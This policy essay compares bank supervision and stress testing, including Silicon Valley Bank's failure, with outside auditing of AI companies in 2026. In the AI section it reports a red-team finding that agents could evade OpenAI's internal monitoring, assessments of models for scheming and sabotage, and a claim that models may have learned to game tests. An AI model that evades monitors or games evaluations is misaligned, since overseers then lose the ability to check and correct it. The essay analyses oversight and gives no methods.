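Higher bank capital is not proof that a crisis is less likely. Barr (2026) reviews the research in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that capital of 15% to 23% of risk-weighted assets would have absorbed banks' losses in most past crises in rich countries. The 32 banks are near the bottom of that range or just below it, depending on which kinds of capital one counts. Jordà and colleagues found that economies whose banks had more capital recovered faster after a crisis. They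 also found that higher capital did little to make a crisis less likely, which Barr does not mention.

Sarin and Summers, however, reported in 2016 that market measures such as the volatility of bank shares showed little sign that large banks were safer than before the crisis. They suggested that the banks had become less profitable, so their shares offered less protection than the accounts implied. This is serious counter-evidence, but investors before 2008 plainly overestimated how safe the banks were, so the comparison makes the earlier period look safer than it was.

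Events have not settled the question either. The banks survived the start of the pandemic in 2020, which Barr attributes partly to the reforms and partly to massive government intervention. The government intervened again in 2023.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California served technology companies, and its assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

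Supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems before it failed. The Federal Reserve's own review, which Barr led and published that April, found that in 2021 examiners had criticised the bank's planning for a sudden loss of deposits. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and supervisors had not finished an enforcement action they began preparing in 2022. The review mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also faulted supervisors for not making the bank fix its problems sooner. It said that lighter rules and a shift in supervisory policy had contributed by raising the burden of proof staff had to meet before acting.

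Examiners had the bank's figures and the power to act, but no deadline forced them to decide. An unresolved finding, like an action item at BP's refinery, could remain open while the danger grew. The usual explanation for neglect, that a measure is missing, does not fit this failure very well, because interest-rate risk is among the easiest risks in banking to calculate.

The failure also exposed a gap in the system-wide rules. Silicon Valley Bank was not one of the eight banks with a surcharge, and its first stress test was not due until 2024. But when it failed, the government protected all its depositors, saying that losses might spread to other banks. That fear was reasonable, since American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on their bonds at the end of 2022. As in the example of the two banks, many banks held the same kind of asset, although none was large enough to look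 dangerous alone.

Critics have drawn opposite lessons. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents. Power's account of auditing partly supports this view, as does the fact that 31 findings did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank from failing. Barr objects that regulators now propose to give less weight to risk management, which is a leading indicator, and more to backward-looking measures of a bank's finances. Silicon Valley Bank looked profitable until shortly before it failed, which supports his objection.

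Barr also reports that the number of matters requiring attention at the largest banks fell by about half between 2024 and the end of 2025. The share of large banks rated well managed doubled after the rating rules changed. These figures could mean either less paperwork or fewer warnings. The Federal Reserve has also cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, according to *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026), so examiners have less time to find problems.

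### A test that banks can see in advance

A bank's stress test result normally sets part of its capital requirement, so banks want to know what the test will contain. Industry groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, seeking more openness and a say in the process. The Fed had announced changes that month. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* records Bowman's complaint that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

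In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that banks would game the test and that the results would provide "illusory comfort". The Fed proposed the scenarios for the 2026 test that same month, but the test used the banks' balance sheets from the end of December. A bank therefore had two months in which it could sell assets that would do badly in the scenario and buy others that would do badly only in a different recession. Using balance sheets from before the scenarios appear would remove much of this opportunity, but banks could still try to guess next year's scenario from this year's.

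In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep existing stress-test requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. The 2026 test therefore had no effect on how much capital banks needed. Its scenario included 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in house prices and a 39% fall in commercial property prices. The 32 banks tested would have lost nearly $708 billion, and their common equity ratio would have dropped from 12.8% to 11.2%, far above the 4.5% minimum. This drop was smaller than in recent years, partly because the Fed's models projected more interest income. The scenario also assumed falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of the kind of bonds that ruined Silicon Valley Bank.

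The board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year the public can comment on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, a bank's requirement will depend on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly changes in requirements without much effect on their overall level (鲍 (Bao), *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn). One change makes the test stricter for banks with large trading businesses, which will face two market shocks and have the worse result counted.

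The estimate of half agrees with simple arithmetic. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are three years' results, the requirement changes from (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 to (*x*₂ + *x*₃)/2, a change of (*x*₃ − *x*₁)/2. If the results vary at random around a steady level, the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging. But if a bank becomes riskier and stays that way, its requirement will also rise by only half the proper amount in the first year. Averaging reduces noise but delays the response, and the delay matters most for a bank growing as quickly as Silicon Valley Bank did.

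The banks have a fair argument for openness. Outsiders can find mistakes in a published model, and a company should be able to learn why a regulator has raised its costs. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward when a measure captures only part of the job. But a test with no consequences may become as easy to ignore as Facebook's optional fairness tool, so supervisors would need other ways to make banks act on its findings.

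### The price of being large

In March 2026 the Fed also proposed changes to the surcharge, which Barr says would reduce the largest banks' common equity requirements by 3.8%, or $33 billion. He supports some of the changes, such as using averages over the year instead of year-end figures, which banks can adjust just for that day.

Barr mainly objects to how the proposal treats short-term loans from investors, who can withdraw them quickly in a panic. The Fed intended these loans to account for 20% of the banks' scores in its own formula, but they came to account for about 30% because banks relied on them more than it expected. The proposal would bring their share back to 20%. Barr argues that if the danger is larger than the Fed thought, it should not count for less. His argument is hard to answer, unless the increase to 30% came from some other flaw in the formula.

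The industry has a better case against the surcharge formula's fixed coefficients. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026), from the Financial Services Forum, the large banks' trade group, notes that under these coefficients a bank's score can rise as the economy grows, even if the bank is no more important to the system. Indexing the formula to the size of the economy would fix this, but the surcharge proposal also includes a one-time reduction, which Barr calls arbitrary.

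The banks disagree about which risks should count. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America objected to a change in how the formula treats short-term funding, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The Fed scheduled a vote on the final capital and surcharge rules for 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

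Together with other recent and proposed changes, the March proposals would lower the largest banks' requirements for a broader kind of capital by 6%, or $60 billion. The regulators say that banks would still have substantially more capital than before the crisis. If keeping the $60 billion as capital costs banks 5% a year more than borrowing it, they pay an extra $3 billion a year. Barr cites an official study whose lower estimate implies that a crisis like that of 2008 costs the United States $2.9 trillion. On those figures, the capital would be worth its cost if it reduced the yearly chance of such a crisis by about a tenth of a percentage point. Banks can measure the $3 billion every year, but a change that small in the risk of an event that happens a few times a century is impossible to detect.

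## Outside auditors at AI companies in 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave unusually deep access to outside reviewers whom the companies had chosen. Anthropic compared its reviewers to resident bank examiners, though bank examiners work for a public body and a bank cannot send them away. Outside reviewers may notice harms that a company's safety team has neglected, but they may neglect the same harms, especially if the company asks them only to check what it already measures.

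### Six assessors at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

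In a September essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators would report incidents, help judge whether models and their training are aligned, and "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". This covers much of what a frontier safety framework deals with, but it is unlikely to lead evaluators to look for loss of skill. Evaluators who verify commitments start from a list that the company wrote, and a diffuse harm never produces an incident to report.

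Anthropic used broader language in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), its announcement of a partnership with the consulting firm, writing that embedded evaluators can also "identify blind spots". But the tasks it lists for Accenture are testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so its consultants may be well placed to see employees losing skills, but they also have a commercial reason not to draw attention to it.

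Anthropic pays Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although the company let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has other funding, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

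Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at will.

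The October terms answer part of this criticism, since Anthropic cannot block a report. Removing METR would also look very bad for Anthropic, which gives the reviewers some protection. The objection about staffing is harder to answer, because Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees in late 2025, or over 300 for each of the six assessors. The assessors have to choose what to examine, and they will probably choose the subjects they know best.

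### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which tries to explain how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

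An agreed scope can leave reviewers free to choose their methods but not their subject. That freedom helps them find abilities that the company's own tests missed, but it does not help them find harms outside that subject. OpenAI has described its earlier outside testing as open-ended because the testers applied their own methods, but each assessment concerned a particular ability. For GPT-5, the subjects included working for long periods without supervision, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. In July 2026, Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

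The choice of organisations narrows the scope further. All four specialise in what models do or how they work internally, and none mainly studies how they affect users, schools or labour markets.

### What access revealed

In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, about the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor AI agents inside the company. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a research group, had tested it for three weeks with deep access. They found several ways in which an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when they began. Nobody could have discovered these gaps by testing the public product. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

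METR came closer to assessing a structural risk in autumn, when it studied how quickly Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. Faster research gives everyone else less time to adapt, even though no product is at fault. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

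The reviewers could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false and the difference is small, but outsiders had no way to notice it.

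Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's main estimate still appeared, but readers have to take METR's word for much of it.

METR already studied loss of control over AI and the pace of AI research. Its findings are good evidence that access reveals gaps within a reviewer's own field, but they are not evidence that access leads reviewers to harms outside it.

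### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to five. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their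 work.

None of the five commitments covers whether the auditor may publish, what the company may redact or who pays the auditor, although the word "hire" suggests that the companies will pay. An auditor's report might therefore never leave the company.

The companies are scheduled to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could use that time to help write demanding standards, but more likely, each will check a company against rules the company wrote for itself, much as the oil industry largely decided for itself which of its failures to count.

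The terms "model safety" and "technical safety controls" also direct attention to the product. At the White House, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But a structural risk can come from technology that works as intended, as the European railways did in 1914. The White House is considering making the accord binding, which would make these terms much more important.

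### A proposal that sets structural risks aside

The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues is much more detailed. Auditors would examine four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence and psychosis brought on by AI. The list is not designed to cover structural risks. The proposal's examples of these include gradual loss of skill, economic transformation, and a society that becomes more vulnerable to power cuts because it relies on AI.

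The main reason is that there is no direct link to one company's conduct. Auditors also need something to judge the company against, and the four categories largely match companies' own policies, industry standards and recent laws. Brundage and colleagues see auditing as one layer of protection, alongside separate checks on how particular industries use AI. They expect the scope to change, and think someone could accept their design but prefer a different list of risks.

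These are good reasons not to ask an auditor how many jobs Anthropic has destroyed, but weaker reasons to leave the subject out, because an auditor can examine what a company does about a harm without calculating its share of the blame. The auditor could check whether the company's researchers had studied loss of skill, whether anyone had stopped them from publishing, and whether the results had reached the people who approve launches. Brundage and colleagues are open to disclosure about structural risks, which leaves some room for such checks.

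They also warn that it is easy to "audit what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". For example, an auditor might approve a well-guarded public chatbot and never look at a riskier model that only employees use. To prevent this, they propose auditing the company as a whole, with one of four levels of assurance.

| Level of assurance | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor does |
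|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Tests one system and largely trusts the company's statements |
| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Examines any area of concern |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Looks for deliberate deception |

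In January, Brundage and colleagues thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to do such work. At the high level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay, and Accenture's arrangement does not meet that condition.

Audits of whole organisations were still uncommon in August 2026, as the Singapore Consensus noted. The closest to an exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed companies rather than single models. The participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, but METR needed their approval for what it disclosed.

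Auditing the whole company gives auditors more to examine, but it doesn't broaden the kinds of harm they look for. An auditor with authority to examine every system and decision might still have no reason to ask about loss of skill.

### Does a standard narrow the view?

An audit needs a standard, and people can most easily write one for something they can already check. If a company has to pass, its safety staff will work on what the auditor checks, as Power's account would predict. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, people improve the measure instead of the outcome. An audit can miss even a harm that the standard lists. For instance, an auditor could find OpenAI fully compliant on manipulation because its Frontier Governance Framework sets no threshold for it that the company could fail.

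EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. That is sensible, but reviewers who need a repeatable test before they can report a problem will mostly report measurable problems.

Outside reviewers already work without settled standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that much of the talk about auditing is premature. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and training may have taught models to game the tests. METR assesses such risks anyway, using interviews, internal documents and its own judgement. If reviewers can do that for loss of control, others could do it for emotional dependence. The lack of a standard is therefore not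 a good reason to examine one before the other, though severity may be.

Open-ended review also has risks. Brundage and colleagues warn that flexible standards let companies shop for a lenient auditor. Two reviewers with different interests may also produce reports that nobody can compare. When reviewers rely on judgement, outsiders need to see the evidence behind it. Cotra argues for publishing that evidence for this reason, and heavy redaction does so much damage because it hides the evidence.

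### Wording that would show the difference

The instructions to reviewers should be an early sign of which effect to expect. The first three instructions in the table paraphrase the companies' own descriptions, and the fourth is an invented alternative.

| Instruction | Who chooses the harms | Could it lead to loss of skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the company keeps its safety commitments | The company | Only if a commitment mentions it |
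| Test a particular ability by any method | Whoever names the ability | Hardly |
| Identify blind spots | The reviewer | Possibly |
| Report any serious harm to which the company may be contributing, whether or not a policy, test or standard covers it | The reviewer | Yes |

The word "contributing" matters in the last instruction because no single company causes a structural harm. Without the final clause, a company could reply that the reviewer had exceeded the scope.

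Even this wording would achieve little if the reviewers spent all their time on sabotage. A contract could reserve a tenth of their hours for harms that the company does not test for, and let the reviewers choose which ones. For a full-time team of six, that would be a combined three working days a week. At least some of the reviewers would need to know about psychology, education or labour markets.

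Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state which risks it excluded and why. After a few years, readers could compare those exclusions with the findings. If nearly all the findings were breaches of the company's own policies, auditing would probably have strengthened the tendency to focus on harms that can be checked. Findings about harms that no policy mentioned would suggest that giving auditors open access works, particularly if the company then changed a product. Redactions would have to leave the subject of each finding visible, or outsiders could not make the comparison.
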